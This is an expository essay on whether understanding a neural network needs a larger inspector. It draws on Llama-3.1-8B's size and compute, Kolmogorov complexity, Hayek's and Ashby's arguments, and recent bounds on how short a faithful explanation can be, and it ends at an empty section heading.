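# Does understanding a neural network require an inspector larger than it?

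## What "larger" and "understanding" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Reading those numbers one by one reveals very little, so researchers in the field of interpretability study trained networks to work out how the numbers turn an input into an output. An objection older than the field holds that a mind or machine can fully explain only things simpler than itself, so understanding a network would require something larger than the network. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about the human brain in the 1950s.

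The target is the network being inspected. The inspector is the person, program or other network that inspects it, together with its tools and storage. Whether the inspector has to be larger depends on what "larger" measures and what counts as understanding, and people who disagree often have different measures in mind.

### A reference model

Meta released the language model Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024. It is small by 2026 standards, but its weights are public and its dimensions keep the arithmetic simple. A language model takes a piece of text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Llama-3.1-8B computes these probabilities using 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers set by training. Each takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so together they fill 16 GB.

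A program cuts the text into tokens and looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each. The lists then pass through 32 layers, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list, and a feed-forward step, which expands every list to 14,336 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the last token's list into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary (*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, 2025). The program picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the text and starts again.

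Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of weights, and to multiply a list of numbers by it, the computer multiplies each weight by one number from the list and adds the product to a running total. Each weight therefore takes two arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOPs. This gives the rule of thumb that one pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, or 16 billion FLOPs per token for the reference model. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online engineering guide How To Scale Your Model, derives this rule, and the research group EleutherAI also uses it. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others during attention, which grows with the length of the text. By the guide's formula, this extra work equals all the rest once the text is eight times as long as the list of numbers for one token, which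 is about 33,000 tokens for the reference model.

Activations are the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. An inspector can therefore copy, measure and search the weights as a finite file. The running system combines that file with an input and a computation, and its behavior can differ for every input.

### Stored bits and Kolmogorov complexity

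An inspector can exceed its target in stored bits, working memory, computing time or skill. Even stored bits, which look like the easiest to compare, depend on how the file is encoded, including the target's 16 GB. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied language models that store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough scale of the number) and seven for the digits. Only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occurred, and a few of those accounted for most of the weights. Giving the common exponents short codes cut the instruction-tuned version of the reference model from 16.06 GB to 11.24 GB, and the original weights could be recovered bit for bit. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the limit for this type of compression at about 10.6 bits per weight.

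The limit on compressing a file is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it exactly. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but the 19-character program `print("01"*1000000)` produces it, so its complexity is at most a couple of hundred bits. But a million bits from coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that quotes them in full. This is because there are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−20</sup> programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can have such a program. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

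Any working compressor gives an upper bound on complexity. For the reference model, the bound is about 11.24 GB plus a small decompression program. The true value may be far lower, but mathematicians have proved that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The 10.6 bits in *ZipServ* are not a lower bound either, because that calculation treats each weight separately and would miss any regularity that runs across many weights. The training code, the training text and a record of every random choice also determine the weights, but even after heavy compression that description would be far longer than the weights themselves. *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a copy of Meta's model card, puts the training text at more than 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at the roughly four characters per token that Meta measured on English.

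A network's weights can also be far more complex than its behaviour. For example, a network with eight billion random weights and a last layer that multiplies everything by zero always outputs zero, so one line describes its behaviour even though its weights can't be usefully compressed. "Larger than the target" might therefore mean larger than the weight file on disk, the shortest program that produces the weights, or the shortest program with the same behaviour.

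### Working memory, computing time and skill

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include the shortest program's running time. A few hundred characters of code can print a trillion digits of pi, but only after a great deal of computing. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure, logical depth, for the running time of a nearly shortest program. For an inspector, too, program length and running time are separate measures.

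Working memory is what a system has to hold while it computes. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text each time it adds a token. In the reference model this cache takes 2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers, or 128 KiB per token at 16 bits each. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens it reaches about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. Meta used only eight key-value heads, against 32 attention heads, partly to keep the cache small. MatX, a chip company, calculates that a typical model with 8 billion parameters and no such reduction needs 280 GB of cache to handle 128 texts of 8,192 tokens at once, more than 30 times the size of its weights. An inspector short of memory can discard the cache and recompute it, but then each new token at the end of a long text takes as much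 computation as the whole text did.

Inspectors with the same storage can differ in computing time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* takes ten tokens a second as the usual figure for human reading speed. At that pace, counting each weight as one token, a person would need 25 years to read the reference model once. Nvidia's H100, a chip for running networks, can read its entire 80 GB memory in about 24 milliseconds. Storage and computing time also don't always rise together across networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks and each token passes through only a few, typically two, so the parameter count can multiply while the computation per token hardly changes.

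Whether an inspector counts as larger also depends on which of the target's computations it is compared with. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token by EleutherAI's rule, so training the reference model on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs. That is about 45 trillion times the compute needed to process a single token. An inspector could easily use more compute than a single pass of the target and still use a tiny fraction of what training took.

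Skill is harder to measure. It is the ability to use bits and time to notice patterns, form hypotheses, devise tests, and write explanations that others can follow. Larger networks tend to have more skill, but the relation is loose. According to Epoch AI, the leading companies' commercial models became smaller and cheaper than those of 2023 while becoming more capable. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in their skill as inspectors, and a smaller network can be better than a larger one.

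### Four grades of understanding

The least demanding thing anyone might call understanding is running the target. The inspector takes the weights and an input, does the arithmetic and gets the target's output. A clerk with the weights on paper could do this, though at one operation per second each token would take about 500 years. Many people would refuse to call this understanding, since the clerk need not have any idea what the numbers are for. A clerk who keeps an exact copy of the target must store at least as many bits as its shortest description, but one who is allowed to consult the target's own weights needs no copy. Whether the inspector is larger than the target therefore depends a good deal on whether those weights count as part of the inspector.

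A more demanding grade is to predict the target's output on a given input with less computation than running it takes. For the reference model this means fewer than 16 billion FLOPs per token, and an inspector that managed it would have found some regularity that the target's own computation does not exploit. It matters a great deal how exact the prediction must be. *Float8@2bits* (2026) describes a method that rounds the weights coarsely and shrinks the base version of the reference model from 15.0 to 4.4 GiB; the average score on eight standard tests falls from 68.9 to 63.2. The copy takes less storage but performs the same multiplications as the original, and its test score measures how often it is right, not how often it agrees with the original. Milder rounding changes outputs too. Zhang and colleagues cite human ratings in which an 8-bit copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model scored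 1277 on coding, against 1293 for the 16-bit version.

An inspector might instead want to establish a property over many inputs, for instance that the target never gives out a certain password, or gives it out on fewer than one input in a billion. The inspector cannot try every input, because there are about 10<sup>51</sup> inputs of just ten tokens. Sampling can support the claim about frequency, but it cannot rule out a rare exception, so the claim of "never" requires some argument from the weights. Other properties are much easier to establish. For example, the design of the reference model's last step ensures that its output probabilities add up to one for every input, and an inspector can see this without reading any weights.

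Most people who ask how a network works want a short account that a person can follow. Because people can read and remember only so much, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary, though not sufficient, for an explanation that humans can interpret. They call an explanation completely faithful only if it uniquely determines the target system's behaviour and a program can compute the target's output probabilities from the explanation and the input, to any desired precision. The file of weights, together with the code that runs it, meets this standard but is useless to a human reader. Theorems on explanation length address how short a faithful explanation can be. However, Suzuki and Wang's standard covers only the target's outputs. An account of how the target works must also describe the steps between input and output, for which there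 is no equally agreed test.

These grades of understanding are not cumulative. The clerk can run the target but has no short account of it. Someone who knows only the network's design can prove that its output probabilities add up to one but cannot predict its next word for any input. A good short account may capture the main mechanism and still give the wrong output on a tenth of inputs.

### Three forms of the claim

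The strong form of the claim is that fully understanding a network always requires an inspector larger than the network. Here "fully" must mean success at all four grades, with complete faithfulness and on every input, and "larger" must refer to one specific sense of size. The claim would be false for that sense if an inspector no larger than the network fully understood even one network.

A weaker claim is that only some kinds of understanding need a larger inspector. For example, a guarantee over all inputs might take far more computing time than the target spends on any one of them, while a useful partial explanation might take less. Another weaker claim is that only some networks of the same size need a larger inspector. The network that multiplies everything by zero is an example of why size alone might be a poor guide, but nobody trains a network to do that, so the claim is interesting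 only if the networks people do train also differ in this way.

These claims need different evidence. A philosophical argument or a theorem could support the strong form, which covers every network. To decide between the weaker ones, researchers have to look at particular cases: tiny networks that they have tried to explain completely, the size of the tools they use on language models, and experiments that vary the size of the explaining model while keeping the target the same.

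## Arguments from philosophy and cybernetics

### Hayek's argument

Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) gives the most detailed defence of the claim that no mind can fully explain its equal. It describes the brain as an apparatus for classification. In Hayek's theory, a nerve impulse is a sensation of red or of cold only because of the other impulses it tends to set off, through connections that past experience has built. To perceive something is to class it with other things that have similar effects.

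Hayek treats explanation as a kind of classification too. A person explains an event by building a model of it in the brain from parts whose behaviour the brain has already learned. The model lets the person tell which elements of the situation produced the result and how changing one of them would change the result. Building such a model requires classifying many elements at once, so any limit on classification also limits explanation.

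Hayek then tried to prove a limit by counting. He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, so an object that a brain sorts under ten headings has a complexity of ten. To respond differently to any two objects that differ under any heading, a classifier needs a separate response for every combination of headings. If each heading either applies or doesn't, ten headings give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, and n headings give 2<sup>n</sup>. He measured the classifier's complexity by its number of different responses. Since 2<sup>n</sup> is always greater than n, he concluded that a classifier must be more complex than anything it classifies. A brain that builds models must be more complex still, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.

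He illustrated this with two machines. A machine that sorts objects by length must have a different response for each of many lengths, though each object has only one length. On a calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999, 500 million pairs of numbers add up to that total alone, so the machine can do more different sums than it can display the number of.

Hayek concluded that a brain can't fully explain itself or another brain of the same complexity. A more complex brain might explain ours but not itself. He also thought people couldn't fully explain one mental process without explaining the rest, because each process gets its character from its relations to all the others.

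Hayek argued that a brain cannot exactly predict itself, but he left room for short accounts that omit the detail. He distinguished the full explanation of a particular event from an "explanation of the principle", which covers only what many events have in common. Someone who knows how clocks work can explain why the hands turn at a constant speed without being able to predict where a particular clock's hands will be at a given moment. Physicists understand how waves form on water, but they will probably never predict the shape of a single ocean wave. Hayek regarded his own book as an explanation of the principle for the mind.

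Hayek also conceded that people who know the principle might build a machine that reproduces the action of a brain and predicts what it will do, much as engineers build calculators whose results they can't foresee. A later essay, *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, attributes to him the claim that neither man nor machine could ever predict the human mind, but paragraph 8.81 of Hayek's book leaves open the logical possibility that a machine could. He ruled out only prediction by an unaided mind. An inspector includes its tools and storage, so his conclusion doesn't carry over to inspectors without further argument.

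### What Hayek's numbers compare

Hayek's proof is flawed because he measured the object and the apparatus in different ways. He counted the object's properties but the apparatus's possible responses. Objects with ten yes-or-no properties come in 1,024 varieties, and a row of ten switches can also be set in 1,024 ways, so one switch per property is enough to record any such object exactly. Measured the same way, the object and the apparatus have ten bits each. The same reasoning applies to the sorting machine. Its pointer can stop at many lengths, but it stops at only one for each object, and the object could also have had many lengths.

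An apparatus that keeps a separate record for every possible object still needs at least as many bits as it takes to tell the objects apart. Nine switches, for example, have only 512 positions, so if there were more than 512 possible objects, at least two would have to share a position. The apparatus must therefore store at least as many bits as the object, but it doesn't have to store more.

Explaining one particular network may take less than this. One reason Hayek gave for the apparatus needing extra complexity was that it must represent how each element would behave in many other situations. However, a single rule can cover any number of situations. "Multiply the input by three" gives the answer for every number, and the reference model applies the same few operations in each of its 32 layers. A list of all the model's responses would be far longer than its weights, but the weights and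 a short program determine every entry.

Hayek later used a different measure of complexity. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, quotes a 1964 essay in which complexity is the smallest number of distinct variables that a formula or model needs to reproduce a phenomenon. Fiori objects that very elementary structures can also contain many variables, and that the connections between variables explain more than their number does. Hayek's later measure is close in spirit to Kolmogorov complexity, because both measure the smallest complete description, and the jump from n to 2<sup>n</sup> disappears under either one.

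### The Pugh aphorism

A one-sentence version of the argument is much better known: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh printed it at the head of a chapter and credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, dating it to "around 1938". That would make it older than Hayek's book, but the date comes from a footnote the son wrote some forty years later. O'Toole also found two texts from 1980 that credit the biologist Lyall Watson. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists the elder Pugh as a physicist. The quotation site Quotewise instead credits the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, who was born in 1929 and would have been eight or nine in 1938.

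The aphorism compares how hard a brain is to understand with how much its owner can understand. Both presumably fall as brains get simpler. The aphorism holds only if the owner's ability stays below the difficulty at every level of complexity, and it gives no reason to think so. It also treats "we" as a single brain, whereas the people who study brains divide up the work, write down their results and use computers. The biologist Edward O. Wilson reported in *The Brain*, a 1998 issue of *Daedalus*, that most brain researchers find the idea of a mind too complicated to understand itself "unjustifiably defeatist", though their opinion doesn't settle the question either.

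### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. One of its founders, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, described regulation as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for that disturbance and response. The regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome within an acceptable range, as a body does when it holds its temperature steady in changing weather.

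Ashby first considered tables in which the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. Suppose that such a table has nine disturbances and three responses. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to use a new response for each disturbance, so it runs out after three, and the fourth disturbance forces a second outcome. Each outcome can therefore occur for at most three disturbances, so nine disturbances force at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes, however well the regulator is designed.

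He called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>

Here V<sub>O</sub> is the variety of the outcomes, V<sub>D</sub> that of the disturbances and V<sub>R</sub> that of the responses. This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby's example is a press photographer who has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. The camera needs at least twenty settings to make all the negatives equally sharp and bright. Ashby pointed out that no experiment could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how letters can fill a rectangular table.

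Under Ashby's law, a regulator can be less complex than whatever it regulates, so the law does not support Hayek. V<sub>D</sub> counts only disturbances, and many disturbances make no difference to the outcome. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the lower limit on V<sub>O</sub> falls by log k, a reduction that *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering. A thick wall, for example, evens out many changes in the weather without anyone responding to them.

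The following table rearranges another of Ashby's tables so that each row corresponds to one response. It has five disturbances and four responses, and outcomes repeat within every row.

| Response | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Disturbance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | b | a | d | d | d |
| β | d | d | a | b | a |
| γ | a | a | a | a | b |
| δ | a | d | a | b | d |

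A regulator can hold the outcome at a by responding with γ to disturbances 1 to 4 and with β to disturbance 5. It needs only two responses for the five disturbances, and it only has to detect whether disturbance 5 has occurred. If the target is d, the regulator can respond with β to disturbances 1 and 2 and with α to the others. Two responses are again enough, but the regulator now has to distinguish disturbances 1 and 2 from the rest. So the distinctions it must make depend on its goal as well as on the system. No regulator can hold the outcome at b, because no response to disturbance 2 leads there.

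An exercise in Ashby's book shows how small these requirements can be compared with the world outside. An insect must defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second, so it needs ten bits a second. Its optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, or 2,000 bits a second in total.

An inspector can be in the same position. Suppose the goal is to keep a neural network from giving out a password. A filter that blocks every reply containing that exact password has two responses, pass and block. It fits in a few hundred bytes, compared with 16 GB for the reference model, and it works on every input. It doesn't explain why the network would produce the password, so it achieves control without much understanding. It would also let through the password spelled backwards, and it must make more distinctions for each further disguise it has to catch.

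### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a later theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), for a stronger conclusion. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations. If a regulator must contain a model of its system, it might seem to follow that the regulator must be about as large as the system.

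In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system is in one of a set of states S, each with a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that sets, for each state, the probability of each response in a set R. The state and the response together determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

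The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so its response is a function of the state. Suppose that in some state a regulator's responses lead sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another. Moving some probability from the outcome that is less common overall to the more common one makes the probabilities more uneven, which lowers the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while at 60% and 40% it is 0.97 bits. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the outcome.

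Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system if a mapping takes each state of the system to one response. This is much weaker than what most people mean by a model, because the mapping can send many states to the same response. In the table above, the regulator that holds the outcome at a counts as a model even though it responds identically to four of the five disturbances. If a single response worked in every state, a regulator that always gave that response would be a model too. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, although they considered these unnecessarily complex. Their proof sets no minimum size for the regulator.

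In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary of the theorem's original paper possibly the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He noted that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a device that copied its input to its output would count as a model. He then looked for conditions that would actually require a regulator to contain a model.

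In Wentworth's version, the regulator first receives data about the system and keeps part of it in memory. Later it receives a second piece of information, which determines the "game", meaning how good each response is in each state of the system. It must then respond using only its memory and this second piece. The response must be the best possible, and the memory must be as small as possible. The games must also vary enough that whenever two sets of data justify different probabilities for the system's states, at least one game has a different best response for each.

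Under these conditions the memory has to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. If two sets of data lead to the same probabilities, the best response is the same in every game, so a minimal memory won't distinguish them. If the probabilities differ, merging the two cases would give the wrong response in some game.

Wentworth's post is about models, but its theorem also has a consequence for size. Suppose an inspector reads a target's weights once, must be ready for any question about them, and can never look at them again. It has to remember enough to tell any possible weight file from any other, which takes about as many bits as the best compressed copy. If its data are unreliable, it may need more bits than the target. For instance, ten noisy readings of one on-off switch can leave the inspector with eleven different degrees of confidence,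 although the switch has only two positions. An inspector that knows the question in advance only has to remember what is relevant to it, and one that can reread the weights doesn't have to remember them at all.

Some researchers doubt that successful regulators need a model in any ordinary sense. Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software and robots, has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* that these cases suggest the 1970 theorem does not extend easily beyond its restricted setup. They prove instead that an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. On their account the model is partly the observer's interpretation, so having one does not require the agent to store any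 minimum amount of information.

### Yampolskiy's argument about AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied arguments of this kind to AI in a paper he first posted in 2019. He argued that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations they do get. A completely accurate explanation has to include everything that contributed to the decision, which in a large network could mean millions of weights. People can follow a much shorter explanation, but it leaves out some of what contributed to the decision.

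Yampolskiy's argument is a reasonable description of what happens when an unaided person reads a weight file. It holds as a general limit only if no account of a network can be both short and accurate, which may be true of some networks and not others. Theorems on explanation length can better show when such accounts exist. The argument also gives little support to the idea that a larger inspector would solve the problem. A larger network might take in the full explanation, but it would still have to shorten it for a human reader and would lose the same detail.

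### Universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described a single fixed machine that can imitate any other computing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. Ordinary computers work on this principle, since the same processor runs every program a user installs. The fixed part can be very small. A program of a few hundred lines can run the reference model from a weight file roughly a million times larger than the program's text. With a larger file, the same program can run a model with a hundred times as many weights.

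The program doesn't need much working memory either. If it goes through the network one layer at a time and reads the weights from a disk as needed, it must hold 12 KiB for each token: 8 KiB for the token's list of 4,096 numbers and 4 KiB for the current layer's keys and values. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 12 MB. The program is slow, however, because it has to read all 16 GB again for each new token, which takes eight seconds on a disk that delivers two gigabytes a second.

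This refutes the idea that an inspector's own machinery must be more complex than the target's, at least if the inspector only has to run the target. It also helps with more demanding kinds of understanding. If some larger program could find a short account of how a network works, a small universal machine could find the same account by running that program, although it would take longer and need space to store the program. The machine would then no longer be small in stored bits, but the complexity of the part that runs the program sets no limit of its own. This also applies to a person following instructions on paper, who is a universal machine too, though a very slow one.

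Hayek's measure, the number of different responses a device can give, fits this picture if it counts external storage such as a notebook. Each added bit of storage doubles that number, so a person has more possible responses with a notebook than without one. Hayek's limit applied to the brain alone, and people can add storage without changing their brains. They still have to pay for the storage and wait for the result, and someone has to write or train the larger program.

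### Programs that print their own text

Hayek's second argument, which doesn't rely on counting, is that a complete picture of the world would have to include the mind that forms the picture. It would therefore contain a picture of the picture, then a picture of that, and so on without end. He called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction.

Computer programs can avoid this regress. The following program, in the language Python, prints its own text exactly, apart from a line break at the end:

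`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The program is 31 characters long. It stores the 16-character template in quotation marks under the name s. The final instruction replaces %r in the template with a quoted copy of the template itself. The doubled percent sign comes out as a single one, so the result is the whole program. The program never stores a complete copy of itself, only the template, which it uses both as instructions for what to print and as the text that replaces %r.

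The trick is not special to Python. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computation on a program's text, there is a program that performs that computation on its own text. A program can therefore work out its own length or search itself for a particular instruction. By Suzuki and Wang's standard, the printed text is a completely faithful explanation, because it determines everything the program does. But it is no more useful to a human reader than a weight file, so self-description alone provides very little understanding.

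Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, compares Hayek's limit to another result of Turing's, the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. This gives little support to the claim about size, because the proof rules out such a program at any length, so a larger inspector would fail too. It may still be obvious whether a particular program stops. For example, one pass of the reference model always stops after its 32 layers.

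Something like Hayek's regress returns if a program tries to predict its own behaviour by running its own text. The copy it runs would also have to run a copy, and so on, so the program would never finish. Two peers that try to predict each other by simulation face the same difficulty. The program may be able to finish if its behaviour is simple enough to work out without a full run. The obstacle to self-prediction is running time, since the program can have its complete text from the start.

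## How short a faithful explanation can be

Kolmogorov complexity measures a system and its explanation in the same unit, which Hayek's counting argument does not. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this measure to prove that an error-free explanation of an AI system can't be simpler than the system.

Rao treats the system as a function from inputs to outputs. The system's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives its output for every input. An explanation is a second function that approximates the first. If the two agree on every input, they are the same function, so the explanation's shortest program can't be shorter than the system's.

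An error-free explanation of a network can't be shorter than the complexity of the function the network computes. This is very nearly true by definition, because complexity is the length of the shortest exact description and an error-free explanation is an exact description. The result doesn't identify which networks behave in complex ways. It applies to the function, not the weight file, so a network that multiplies everything by zero still has a one-line explanation, even if its weight file is large.

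The theorem also sets a maximum. The system's own shortest program is an error-free explanation, so the minimum length of such an explanation equals the system's complexity. For the reference model, that is at most about 11.24 GB, the size of its losslessly compressed weights. An inspector that has to store a complete explanation may therefore need as many bits as the target's behaviour requires, but the theorem doesn't imply that it needs more.

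The theorem also doesn't limit how good a shorter explanation can be. A program could correctly tell whether a number is even, except for one particular number of 1,000 random digits. An exact description has to include those digits, which take about 3,300 bits. "It tells whether a number is even" takes a few dozen characters and is wrong on only one input. Rao's theorem guarantees that the short version is wrong on some input, but the error could be this rare. Rao also points out that a local explanation, which covers only some of the inputs, can be much simpler than one that covers them all.

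Rao then argues that systems with many input dimensions are especially hard to explain. The argument uses functions whose output changes only gradually with the input. One can approximate such a function with a table that divides the range of each input into, say, ten parts and stores one output value for each resulting cell. With 100 inputs, the table has 10<sup>100</sup> entries. But a table is only one way to write an explanation, so its size sets only an upper limit on the length needed.

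### Performance and explanation length

Suzuki and Wang proved a more informative result in 2026, which links the length of an explanation to how well the system does its job. They measure performance by surprise, which is −log<sub>2</sub> Q bits for an output that the model gives probability Q. An output with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and an output with probability 1/1,024 has a surprise of ten bits. A good model gives correct outputs a high probability, so their surprise is low.

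The proof turns an explanation into a program that prints the correct output. A completely faithful explanation lets the program calculate the probability of every possible output. The program then divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each output and as long as its probability. A binary fraction that falls inside a stretch identifies that output. For example, if four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 identify them. An output with a probability of 1/8 then needs three digits, the same as its surprise. In Suzuki and Wang's version, the code is at most four digits longer than the surprise.

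The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together make up one program that turns the input into the correct output. That program can't be shorter than the complexity of the output given the input. It also needs a marker to show where the explanation stops and the code starts, which costs about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length. This gives

S + E + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(E + 1) ≥ C + c

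Here S is the surprise, E is the length of the explanation in bits, C is the complexity of the output given the input, and c is a constant that is the same for every AI system, input and output. The inequality also holds for averages over many inputs.

If an output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model assigns it 200 bits of surprise, then, ignoring the constant, E + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(E + 1) must be at least 800, so the explanation needs at least about 780 bits. An ASCII character (an ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark) takes seven bits, so this is about 112 characters. If the model gave the correct output probability 1, its surprise would be zero and the explanation would need at least about 980 bits, or 140 characters. If the surprise were 1,000 bits, the inequality would set no minimum length.

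The inequality therefore requires long explanations only for models that contain information about their outputs that can't be worked out from the input. Suppose the correct output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible model's surprise is also 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be as short as "all series are equally likely". If the correct output is instead always the same 300-digit random number, a good model has memorised it, and the explanation has to contain it.

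Suzuki and Wang show that entropy would not capture this difference. A model's average surprise is never lower than the entropy of the correct outputs, so if entropy replaced complexity in the inequality, an explanation of length zero would always satisfy it.

Some researchers conclude that four conditions can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and an explanation short enough for people to interpret. Few users would give up good performance, and when the environment is human language, nobody can make it simpler. They therefore recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The alternative is to replace the system with a simpler one that performs worse but can be explained completely.

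### How much the inequality requires

The example has only 112 characters. A program can always print an output by quoting it, so an output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. An answer of 500 words has about 2,800 characters, or some 20,000 bits, so no single answer of that length can require an explanation much longer than that. The reference model's weights take up 128 billion bits, more than six million times as many. For a single input, the inequality is therefore compatible with an explanation that a person can read in a few minutes.

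An explanation of the whole model has to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang note that it must therefore be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant, but their inequality also implies a stronger bound. Consider a system that runs the model separately on each question in a list and outputs all the answers. An explanation of the model, with a fixed addition, also explains this system. If the list produces ten million unrelated answers, each with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a surprise of 200, the explanation needs about 800 bits per answer, or eight billion bits (1 GB) in total.

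The total can't exceed about 90 billion bits, because the reference model's compressed weights are that long and are themselves a completely faithful explanation. The model could therefore keep up this performance for at most about 112 million such questions. After that, its surprise would have to rise, because it would have no room to store more answers. So the longest explanation the inequality can require is set by how much information the model holds that no shorter rule would reproduce.

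The constant also matters more than the worked example suggests. Suzuki and Wang define a faithful explanation using a fixed program that reads the explanation and calculates probabilities from it, and their proof subtracts three times the program's length from the bound. If the explanation is computer code, this program can be short. If it is in English, the program has to interpret English, and the best programs for that are language models with billions of parameters. The inequality then imposes no constraint for an output of ordinary length.

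A faithful explanation can be shorter when its reader already has relevant knowledge, as readers usually do. "It answers with the capital of the country" is a complete account for a reader who knows the capitals, but anyone else also needs a list of them. An inspector trained on much the same text as its target could work with shorter explanations than one that starts from nothing, but it has to store that knowledge itself.

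Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave it to later work to measure partial faithfulness and find limits for it. One of their constructions suggests that a partially faithful explanation could be far shorter than a completely faithful one. They start with a simple rule for assigning probabilities to outputs, then move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another, which they can choose to be as complex as they like. A completely faithful explanation has to identify the second output, so it can be arbitrarily long, while the original short rule is still almost exactly right.

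The second limit is computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. Suzuki and Wang observe that current models reuse the same parameters many times, so they perform more operations than they have parameters. They suggest that a theorem that accounted for time might set further limits.

They also can't calculate how complex a real language model's environment is. If someone found a short program that wrote text as well as a large model does, that complexity would be low and the four conditions would no longer conflict. They think this is unlikely because nobody generated good text until large models arrived, but they present that view as a hypothesis.

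### Chaitin's limit on proving complexity

Anyone who finds a short explanation of a network can prove that one exists by writing it down, but proving that none exists can be impossible. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there is a number B such that no proof from those axioms establishes, for any particular string, that its complexity is greater than B.

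Chaitin's proof by contradiction supposes a program that goes through all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards, until it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity greater than B, then prints that string and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, the instructions for the search and the number B. Writing down B takes only about log<sub>2</sub> B bits, or 20 bits if B is a million, so for a large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print. So no such proof exists, and the search never ends.

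A program that checks proofs in ordinary mathematics takes a few hundred lines of code, so B is probably at most tens of kilobytes. So nobody can prove that the reference model's 16 GB of weights cannot be described in one megabyte. The same argument applies to the complexity of a network's behaviour.

There are few short programs, so a function picked at random from a large enough collection, like a random string, almost certainly has no short description. But training favours functions that fit regularities in the data, and a network that has learned a regularity may have a short description for that reason. So the claim that a particular trained network has no short explanation has to be based on failed attempts to compress it.

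### How compressible trained networks are

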